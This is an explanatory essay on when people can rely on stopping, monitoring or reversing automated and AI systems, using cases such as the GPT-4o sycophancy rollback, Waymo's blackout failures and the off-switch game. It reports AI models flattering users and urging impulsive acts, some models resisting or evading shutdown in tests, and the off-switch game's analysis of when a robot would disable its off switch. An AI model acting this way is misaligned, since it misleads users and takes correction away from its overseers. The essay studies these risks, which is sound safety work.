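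Delaying deployment can also do irreversible harm. If a diagnostic program would save a hundred lives a year, then during a year of further testing a hundred people would die whom it could have saved. A regulator who counts only the irreversible harm from deploying will therefore wait too long. Gans worries that even the prospect of regulation could hold back useful AI, and cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

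Developers, by contrast, are biased toward deploying too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage, and Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may also be more optimistic about the risks than everyone else. The company that wants to deploy a system is therefore badly placed to decide alone whether to wait.

People can also make harm easier to repair before they know whether it will occur. Gans worries that AI could produce convincing forgeries of historical records, and suggests a digital library with time stamps that nobody can alter. Historians could then identify a later forgery because it would lack a stamp. But the library would help only with records stamped before the forgeries spread, so even this repair depends on a decision made in advance.

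### Hosted models and open weights

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company completed the release on Friday and watched the first reactions over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, late on Sunday to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

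OpenAI could withdraw the update because it still had the earlier version and ran the model on servers it controlled. That ability made up for a failure of pre-deployment control. The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

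The case partly supports Gans, since real use revealed in a few days what the tests had missed. But OpenAI also had some warning before the release, because the testers were uneasy. The company has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

The rollback stopped further sycophantic replies, but it could not change what people had already done because of earlier ones. If a user quit a job that weekend because the model's replies encouraged it, the rollback did not get the job back.

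Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and pass it on. If OpenAI had published the weights of the faulty update, it could have offered a better version, but people could have kept using the old one. The developer also can't monitor how people use their copies or change the system prompt for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, adds that users can get around built-in safeguards by training the model further. Britain's AI Security Institute still considers easily disabled safeguards somewhat useful, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

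Open weights also have benefits that hosted models don't offer to the same degree. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that they give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they might otherwise lack, and let independent researchers examine a model directly. This means more people can find a model's faults, but nobody can recall it to fix them. The article also warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse.

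A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't do the reverse. Hosting first keeps the choice open, though it delays any benefits of open weights. The developer will learn little from hosting about misuse that begins with removing the model's safeguards, because users of the hosted version can't change the weights. To test for that, it has to have its own staff or outside experts remove the safeguards before it publishes the weights.

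Practice in 2026 is uneven. In April, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as a release meant to gather information about risks before wider deployment. For open-weight releases, which developers cannot take back, *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standards.

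### Small harms that accumulate

Suppose one in every thousand of our AI agent's actions wrongly overwrites a file, and the firm keeps backups for 30 days. Each error can be undone if someone notices it within those 30 days. The agent takes 600 actions an hour for eight hours a day, so it makes about five errors a day. If nobody notices for 60 working days, it will have made about 288 errors, and roughly two thirds of them will be too old to repair.

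Even the remaining errors may take too much work to repair. Someone would have to find them among the agent's 288,000 actions, and reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The firm could instead restore every file from an old backup, but it would lose all the correct changes made since. A harm that is easy to reverse on the day it happens can become irreversible because nobody can find it among the agent's other actions.

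Reversible harm therefore has a time test of its own:

*time to notice + time to repair < time in which repair is still possible at acceptable cost*

This test is usually much easier to pass than the test for preventing the harm, because people may have weeks instead of seconds. If a reviewer spends an hour each day checking 120 randomly chosen actions, the chance of finding at least one error within 20 working days is about 91 percent. The firm can then stop the agent while most of the backups still exist. The chance falls to about 21 percent if only one action in 10,000 is wrong. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognizes an error when they see it.

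Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how errors accumulate when people delegate editing to language models. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, together with pairs of instructions, the second of which should undo the first. For example, a model might have to split a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document each time.

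After 20 edits, the three best models, all since superseded, had lost an average of 25 percent of the documents' content. That is equivalent to about 1.4 percent per edit, but the errors were sparse and severe, so a user who checked a few edits could easily have found nothing wrong. Giving the models tools for reading files and running code did not help, though Laban and colleagues used only a basic set-up. Nobody reviewed the documents between edits, so the results show what happens without operational control, and a careful user might avoid some of the losses.

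The experiment also shows that a short test before deployment can miss differences that appear later. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal, with scores of 91.5 and 91.1 percent. After 20, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3 percent and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1 percent. A short test would have given a buyer no reason to prefer one to the other. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, whose flattering answers might do harm over months even if a single one did not. In its first explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

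People can repair accumulated harm only if they can trace it. An agent may send e-mails, make payments and change databases in many places, and its behaviour may gradually drift as it adapts to what it encounters. If the firm has no record of when the drift began, it can't tell which of those actions to reverse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose drift can't be traced cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU AI Act. It advises providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data and other systems it uses, and the people it affects. A firm that draws up this inventory before deployment at least knows where to look for damage.

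## What if stopping the system is itself dangerous?

When the factory's tank is about to overflow, the operator can switch off the pump and leave it off for a week. Suppose the pump instead circulates cooling water around a chemical reactor, which overheats ten minutes after the water stops. The stop button still works, but pressing it starts a second emergency. The operator can press it safely only if, within ten minutes, the factory can cool the reactor another way or end the reaction.

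A stop button gives people control only if the system has a safe state. A pump that fills a tank is in a safe state as soon as it is off, but a reactor's cooling pump is in one only if the reactor is also cold, and the pump has to run to cool it. The two pumps may be identical, so nobody can tell from the pump alone whether it is safe to stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains them for the company's robot arms:

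| Category | Power | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm may leave its programmed path |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm stays on its path while it stops |
| 2 | Stays on even after the machine has stopped | The arm stops under control and keeps its power |

Cutting the power immediately can be dangerous because some machines need power to stop safely. A cold mill rolls metal into thin sheet under tension. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a sudden power cut leaves that tension in place and may break the sheet, whereas a controlled stop eases it first. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) notes that a magnet holding the workpiece in a machine tool may have to stay on during an emergency stop. Otherwise the piece could fly off while still spinning.

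A controlled stop relies on the machine's controls, which may be the part that has failed. Universal Robots therefore uses a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, if the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of its control system has a fault. Similarly, a firm that tells an AI agent to finish its current step and log off is attempting a controlled stop, which works only if the agent follows the instruction.

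An operator who presses an emergency stop has no time to choose a stop category, so designers have to choose one beforehand. ISO tells them to base the choice on a risk assessment and ensure that the stop creates no new hazards. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015) likewise says the button should stop dangerous functions quickly without creating further risks. ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and the 2015 edition of its standard keeps that exemption (scope reproduced in Genorma, 2015). ISO also treats the emergency stop as a backup that can't replace other safeguards. For example, a manufacturer can't leave the guard off a saw just because the saw has a stop button.

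### Systems that must keep working

A *fail-safe* system goes into a safe state when it fails, usually by stopping. Many lorries have brakes that air pressure holds open against a spring, so the lorry stops if the air leaks out. A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its essential work after a fault, because stopping would be worse. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational because its safe state is on the ground, and it has to fly there. Its designers therefore face another time test:

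*time to reach a safe state < time the system can keep working after the fault*

An airliner two hours from the nearest runway must be able to fly for more than two hours with a fault. Engineers usually achieve this with spare components. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, any one of which can fly it, and each fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail on one flight in a trillion. But if the computers share a programming error that disables all of them on one flight in a million, the risk of losing all three is a million times higher. Three copies of the same AI model would similarly give little protection against mistakes that all three make.

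Stopping even a simple machine can be dangerous. An overheating motor normally switches itself off, but if it drives a fire pump, engineers can have it warn the operator and keep running, because losing the water during a fire is worse than ruining the motor.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

In automated driving, engineers call the safe state a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Depending on the fault, the car may pull off the road or stop in its lane. The European Union's rules for autonomous mobile machinery mention "a safe position and a safe state", and where a car stops matters a great deal.

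On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog delayed some answers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

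At 4 p.m., Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a Chronicle report republished by Mass Transit. The cars then pulled over or drove back to their depots, and the service resumed the next day.

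Waymo's account doesn't include the number of cars that stalled. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, public hearings later established that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times. Together the stops lasted at least 50 hours. Waymo had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so some of them probably stopped more than once. The hearings also established that people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

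A single car waiting at a dark junction with its hazard lights on is probably in an acceptable minimal risk condition, because its passengers are unlikely to be hurt and other drivers can go around it. Several cars stopped at the same junction can block it for everyone, including fire engines. Stopping therefore reduces the risk for each car but not for the city, and each additional stopped car makes the problem worse.

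The cars relied on remote staff as a fallback, and the power cut overloaded the staff just when the cars needed them. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 500 cars each send a request every two hours, the staff receive only about four a minute. If a power cut makes each car ask every 20 minutes, they receive 25 a minute, and a backlog grows until 100 cars are waiting, each for about five minutes. It stops growing there only because waiting cars don't send new requests.

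Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. But Manheim and Homewood hold that preset limits are enough without human oversight only if designers have covered all the relevant scenarios, and Waymo had not adapted its procedure to a large fleet in a large outage.

After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency workers. With the outage information, the cars should request fewer human checks and so get stranded less often, but they also lose some of the checks that Waymo had considered prudent.

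These changes did not prevent cars from getting stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter up with the state. The cars that ran out of power failed the time test for aircraft because they could not keep working long enough to reach a safe place.

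Waymo handled a storm on 18 November 2026 differently. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., when streets flooded. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* mentions one car that blocked a junction and another disabled by the flood. A storm is easier to foresee than a substation fire, so this doesn't show that Waymo would now cope with a sudden outage.

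### When nobody else can do the work

An organization can lose its safe state without any change to the system. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, which 50 clerks used to process by hand, 20 each. Now a program drafts the decisions and ten clerks approve 100 drafts each. In the first week, the office could switch the program off and go back to processing claims by hand. Two years later, it no longer has that option because the other 40 clerks have left.

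If a fault now forces the office to stop the program for ten working days, the ten clerks can process only 200 claims a day, and 8,000 claims pile up. If the office processes 1,200 claims a day once the program is running again, it needs another 40 working days to clear the backlog. Even these figures assume that clerks who have only approved drafts for two years can still process 20 claims a day by hand.

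Such dependence also lengthens the intervention time. A manager who knows that stopping the program will delay thousands of payments will want to be sure of the fault first, and the program will keep making wrong decisions in the meantime.

The fallback doesn't have to replace the whole system. If 150 of the 1,000 daily claims come from people who otherwise couldn't pay for food or rent, ten clerks can process those by hand. But the office needs a way to pick out the urgent claims without the program.

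In San Francisco, people outside Waymo did much of the fallback work. GSMinfo reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, while calls to 911 rose by 40 percent. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's vehicle regulator was drafting standards for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

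### Half-finished tasks

An emergency stop can ruin the "work in progress" that, under ISO's standard, it is meant to protect along with people and machinery. Suppose an AI agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one at 200 a minute, deleting each original after copying it. If someone stops the agent after 25 minutes, half the customers are in each database, and neither database can produce a complete set of bills. The firm would have been better off if the agent had finished or never started.

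Database engineers avoid this problem with *transactions*, groups of steps that take effect either all together or not at all. If the computer crashes halfway through a transaction, the database undoes the steps already taken. This works only for steps the database controls. If the agent has also e-mailed 5,000 customers their new account numbers, the database can't recall those messages.

The firm can make stopping safer by changing the order of the steps. The agent could copy every record, wait for a check, and only then send the e-mails and delete the originals. Stopping it during the copying would just delay the work.

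The firm can also set checkpoints, where the agent can safely leave the work unfinished. If there is a checkpoint after every 1,000 records, the agent may need up to five minutes to reach the next one after someone orders it to stop. Those minutes count toward the intervention time. If the agent is corrupting the records, it can corrupt up to 1,000 more before it stops. An immediate stop would prevent that but might leave the databases inconsistent. The firm therefore needs both kinds of stop and a rule written in advance for when to use each.

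### Copies and effects out of reach

Stopping a system affects only what the operator can reach. When Knight Capital stopped its router, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. An AI agent may have scheduled a payment for next week, started programs on other computers, or sent a request to another company's agent, and all of these can continue after the agent stops. If someone has copied the model's weights to a computer outside the firm, switching off the original has no effect on the copy.

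Sometimes the stop command can't reach the system. The San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned of what could happen when robotaxis lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

Engineers can prepare for lost contact by making the system stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. European Union rules require remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. A firm could similarly give an agent passwords that expire after ten minutes unless a person or a monitor renews them. Programs that the agent has started elsewhere would also lose access if they depend on the same passwords. Expired passwords would not stop a copy of the agent that runs on someone else's computer and needs no access to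 the firm's systems, so the firm has to prevent such copying.

Stopping automatically is safe only if the system has a safe state to stop in. If every robotaxi halted when the phone network failed, an earthquake that knocked out the network could leave hundreds of them blocking ambulances. A drone that loses contact has to land before it switches off, and deactivating a weapon in flight raises similar problems.

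### When does an agent have reason to allow a stop?

An AI agent might also prevent people from stopping it, even without a survival instinct. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show when a robot has reason to leave its off switch alone.

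In the game, a robot can take an action that is worth *U* to a human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot does not know which. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, so the payoffs are the same for both:

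| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that *U* is 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants allows the action if *U* is 10 and stops it if *U* is −10, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The difference of 4 between waiting and acting is the expected harm that the human prevents.

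Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. The robot has a reason to let the human stop it because it can learn about its own goal from the human's decision.

The result therefore depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants and treating her decision as good evidence of it. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting only if she errs less than 40 percent of the time. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if she errs less than 5 percent of the time. If the robot is certain about what she wants, it has no reason to wait when there is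 any chance that she will err.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' fuller model, the human errs more often when little is at stake, and the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The incentive to wait is then

*σ² × R − |μ| × C*

Here *R* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, averaged over the possible values, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, and a human who overrules the robot more or less at random weakens it. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, *U* is fairly certain and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

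Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. This loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. The original model also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human. If it had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself.

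Developers don't program an explicit estimate of *U* into a language model, so they can't check directly whether a model meets the game's conditions. In tests, some models have resisted or evaded being shut down, so firms can't assume an agent will cooperate. They need a way to stop the agent even if it resists, such as revoking its passwords or cutting power to its servers from a system it can't change. This is the software equivalent of a category 0 stop, and it may leave tasks half finished.

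### What must exist before the system starts

Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering quoted in Cyprus Mail, thinks regulators should respond to Waymo's failure in the blackout by requiring proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. The cars got stuck in the blackout because so many needed help at once. To provide that proof, Waymo would therefore have to test, at least in simulation, what happens when most of its fleet needs to stop while the phone network is down and the streets are full.

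A firm that uses an AI agent can stop it at random points in its tasks, measure how long the stop takes, and check what condition the work is left in. It should also test whether the stop works when the agent ignores the instruction. The EU AI Act mentions a stop button that has to halt the system in a safe state, and a firm can't know whether its button does this without such tests.

The fallback needs to be tested too. Our benefits office could process claims without the program for one day every few months. If the ten clerks process only 120 claims instead of 200, they won't finish all 150 urgent ones, and the office can hire or retrain clerks before a real shutdown.

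People can also allow the system to run only while the stop and the fallback are available. Under European Union rules, autonomous mobile machinery must not be able to operate when the function that lets a supervisor monitor and stop it is inactive. The benefits office could run its program only while it employs enough clerks to process the urgent claims by hand. The robotaxi company in the earlier example, whose ten remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute, could keep its fleet below 400 cars so that the workers could keep up even if every traffic light in the city failed.

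## How do the three conditions combine into a decision?

People can rely on operational control of a hazard if they can act in time and stopping the system leaves it in a safe state, because they can then prevent the harm. They can also rely on it if they can detect the harm and undo it afterwards at acceptable cost. If neither is true, the decision to deploy has to carry the control. As a formula:

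*operational control suffices if (in time AND safe to stop) OR reversible*

Acting in time and stopping safely only help together. A nurse may notice at once that a ventilator is pumping too hard, but switching it off doesn't help if the patient can't breathe without it, and even a safe stop doesn't help if it comes after the injury. Reversibility helps by itself, since people who can undo a harm don't need to act quickly or interrupt the system. They still have to correct the fault eventually, or new harm may arise faster than they can repair the old.

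Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations:

| In time? | Safe to stop? | Reversible? | Everyday hazard | What carries the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A robot vacuum cleaner is about to spread mud on a carpet | Operation |
| Yes | Yes | No | A stairlift moves towards a sleeping dog | Operation |
| Yes | No | Yes | A payroll program overpays some staff on pay day | Operation |
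| Yes | No | No | A ventilator with no hand pump beside it pumps too hard | Decision to deploy |
| No | Yes | Yes | A spam filter hides a wanted e-mail | Operation |
| No | Yes | No | An automatic shredder takes in the only copy of a will | Decision to deploy |
| No | No | Yes | A mobile network overcharges for calls | Operation |
| No | No | No | An airbag fires with too much force | Decision to deploy |

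Stopping the payroll program would leave everyone unpaid, and shutting down the mobile network would cut off emergency calls, but both companies can correct the amounts later.

Engineers can sometimes change an answer from no to yes. With a hand pump beside the bed, the nurse can switch off the ventilator and keep the patient breathing. If the shredder held its paper in a tray overnight, the owner would have time to retrieve the will. No such change would give a driver time to correct an airbag, so the manufacturer has to make sure it works correctly before selling the car. Even where operational control suffices, somebody has to check before deployment that each "yes" is true.

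Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, instead choose the form of oversight by the level of risk. They recommend a human in the loop for high and medium risks and a human on the loop for low ones. They acknowledge that human review can cause delay in an emergency, but they don't make the choice depend on whether there is time for review. Airbags are a matter of life and death, but nobody has time to approve each one before it fires. The level of risk shows how much control people need, but working out which kind they can have requires the three conditions.

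### Where the rule is too simple

Each condition is usually met only some of the time. Suppose people respond in time to 95 percent of faults, the stop works safely in 98 percent of those cases, and people can repair the harm from 90 percent of the faults that cause any. People then prevent harm from 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1 percent of faults. The other 6.9 percent cause harm, and for a tenth of those, about 0.7 percent of all faults, the harm is permanent. With ten faults a year, permanent harm occurs about once every 14 years. That may be acceptable if the harm is a ruined carpet, but not if it is a death, so people need to decide how often they would accept a late response before they can judge whether they can act in time.

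The chances may not be independent either. A fault that sets off a dozen alarms at once slows the operator and makes it harder to stop the right thing.

Some harms are so small that neither pre-deployment nor operational control is needed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text adventure game that runs on a language model with its own content filters. They add that developers can easily call a product harmless without thinking about what it does.

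Most systems have several hazards, and the three conditions need to be assessed separately for each. An office agent that edits files and sends payments may pass for file editing, because the firm has backups, but fail for payments. The firm can then refuse the agent, or let it edit files without access to the bank account. Manheim and Homewood want developers to state, separately for every risk and every method of supervision, how fast each failure happens, how severe it is and how easily people can detect it.

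The answers also depend on how the system is used. A self-driving car may be safe because a passenger can take the wheel when rain blocks its sensors. Manheim and Homewood point out that this no longer holds once the car carries only children. Similarly, a car that pulls over and waits for instructions may depend on a passenger to notice that something is wrong, but a car that delivers parcels has no passenger.

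The rule is harder to apply to harm that accumulates, because it covers one event at a time. A mobile network can refund a month of overcharges, but after ten years many of the customers will have moved, changed their bank or died. People therefore have to apply the rule to a long run of actions as well as to a single one, and the answer for the long run may be no.

### How carmakers count on the driver

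Engineers who design a car's electronics already have to decide how far to rely on the driver. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which engineers call ISO 26262, has them rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4, and rises with the probability that the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
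- **Controllability** runs from C1 to C3, and gets worse as fewer people can avoid the harm by reacting in time. C1 means that almost every driver can. C2 means that at least 90 percent of drivers or other road users usually can, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. C3 covers everything worse.

Each scale also has a class 0 for hazards that need no special treatment. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strictly the manufacturer must develop and check the part. Level D is the strictest and level A the mildest. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the most severe hazards, S3, the levels are:

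| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

In the full table, which also covers S1 and S2, the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Suppose a steering fault could kill people (S3) in a situation that cars are often in (E4). If almost every driver can hold the car straight, the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the manufacturer has to meet level B. If many drivers can't, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the manufacturer has to meet level D. The manufacturer therefore has to do more before the car is on the road when drivers are less able to control a fault.

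Controllability is the time test expressed as a percentage. Severity covers reversibility, since nobody can undo a death. Safe states are considered later, when engineers design safeguards that put the car into a safe state after a fault. Exposure has no counterpart in the three conditions, but it matters for the same reason as the ten faults a year above.

The sum also shows how much the level depends on the driver. A potentially fatal fault that almost every driver can control gets the same level, B, as a fault that causes light injuries and that many drivers can't control. The manufacturer therefore needs good evidence of how well drivers can control a fault, and may not have it. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison written for the US road safety regulator, found two obstacles. Proper tests with drivers take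 a lot of time and money for each new design. Engineers also rate controllability before they know how the car will warn the driver, which strongly affects how drivers react.

Her example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. A driver leaves the motorway on a sharply curved ramp with the system still on, its radar stops detecting the car ahead, and the two collide. The severity is S3, but drivers rarely use cruise control on such a ramp (E2), and the standard's examples rate the loss of a driver assistance system as C0 or C1. The sum is at most 6, so the standard requires only ordinary quality management for a possibly fatal collision. Van Eikema Hommes could not see what evidence supported the low controllability rating. She notes that engineers must also rate the hazard in other driving situations and use the worst result, so the final level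 may be higher.

Without valid data, she argues, the cautious course is to assume the worst and use severity alone. In the sum, that means entering E4 and C3, which puts every S3 hazard at level D. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, already relies on severity alone. Some in the car industry object to the cost, while others reply that it is small when spread over many cars.

Passengers in a car without a steering wheel or pedals clearly can't take over, so a cautious engineer has to rate the car's hazards C3.

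### Military software that nobody can interrupt

American military engineers rate hardware by the severity of a possible accident and its probability. They can't do this for software, because a program usually has a single application and no history of failures from which to calculate a probability. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard with the number MIL-STD-882E, therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. The numbers in the table show how rigorously engineers must check the software, with 1 as the most rigorous:

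| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no person or device can detect the problem and safely intervene before the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene, or an operator must act immediately on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another device must complete each command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
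| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At level 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at level 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires nothing.

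If the factory pump from earlier fills a tank with acid, its software could overfill the tank and permanently ruin a river. The department classes significant environmental damage as catastrophic if it is irreversible and critical if it is reversible. If nothing can stop the pump in time, the software is in category 1 and needs level 1 checks for either kind of damage. A float valve that has time to close moves the software to category 2, which still requires level 1 checks for the acid but only level 2 for a liquid that people can clean out of the river. If an operator must also complete each command to the pump, and there are several independent safeguards, the checks fall to level 2 for the acid and level 3 for the other liquid.

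This table includes all three conditions. The rows depend on whether anyone has time to intervene and can do so safely, and the columns depend partly on whether people can reverse the damage. In the top row, software that nobody can interrupt gets the full set of checks for both catastrophic and critical harm, whether or not the damage is reversible. The department is therefore stricter here than the combined rule, which would let people rely on cleaning up the river.

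If a programme leaves level 1 checks incomplete, its engineers must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager must then decide in writing whether to pay for the checks or prepare a formal assessment so that someone with the authority can accept a high risk. The risk must be accepted before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard, and a representative of the users must agree to the acceptance.

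The department also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Engineers should first try to eliminate it through the design, then reduce it through the design, then add safety devices, and then warnings. The last and weakest option is procedures and training, which includes teaching an operator to react quickly. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

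Van Eikema Hommes doubts that category 2 is always safer than category 1. Pilots have had accidents because they were confused about what a partly automated cockpit was doing, and full automation would not have confused them in the same way. She also warns that engineers can hardly prove early in a project that backup safeguards are independent. The standard's current edition is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). In 2024, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with others.

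### The Boeing 737 MAX

One wrong answer can put a hazard in the wrong row of the table. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It was central to the crashes of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed more than 300 people, according to CNN's *Boeing didn't adequately plan for pilot response to 737 Max system failures* (2019).

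When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted wrongly, it assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions". Under the combined rule, this meant answering yes to "in time?". A crash can't be undone, but pilots can fly the plane without MCAS, so they had a fallback if they acted soon enough. The decision therefore depended on how quickly they would react.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigations of both crashes and examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty during 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as expected by Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The pilots had faced several alarms at once. Boeing's assessment had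 not adequately considered how this would affect their response, according to *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, a summary of the board's conclusions.

The NTSB found that the FAA's guidance allowed assumptions like Boeing's and gave no clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once. The board left the analysis of individual pilots' actions to the accident investigations, so its report is about the assumption and does not assign blame to the crews.

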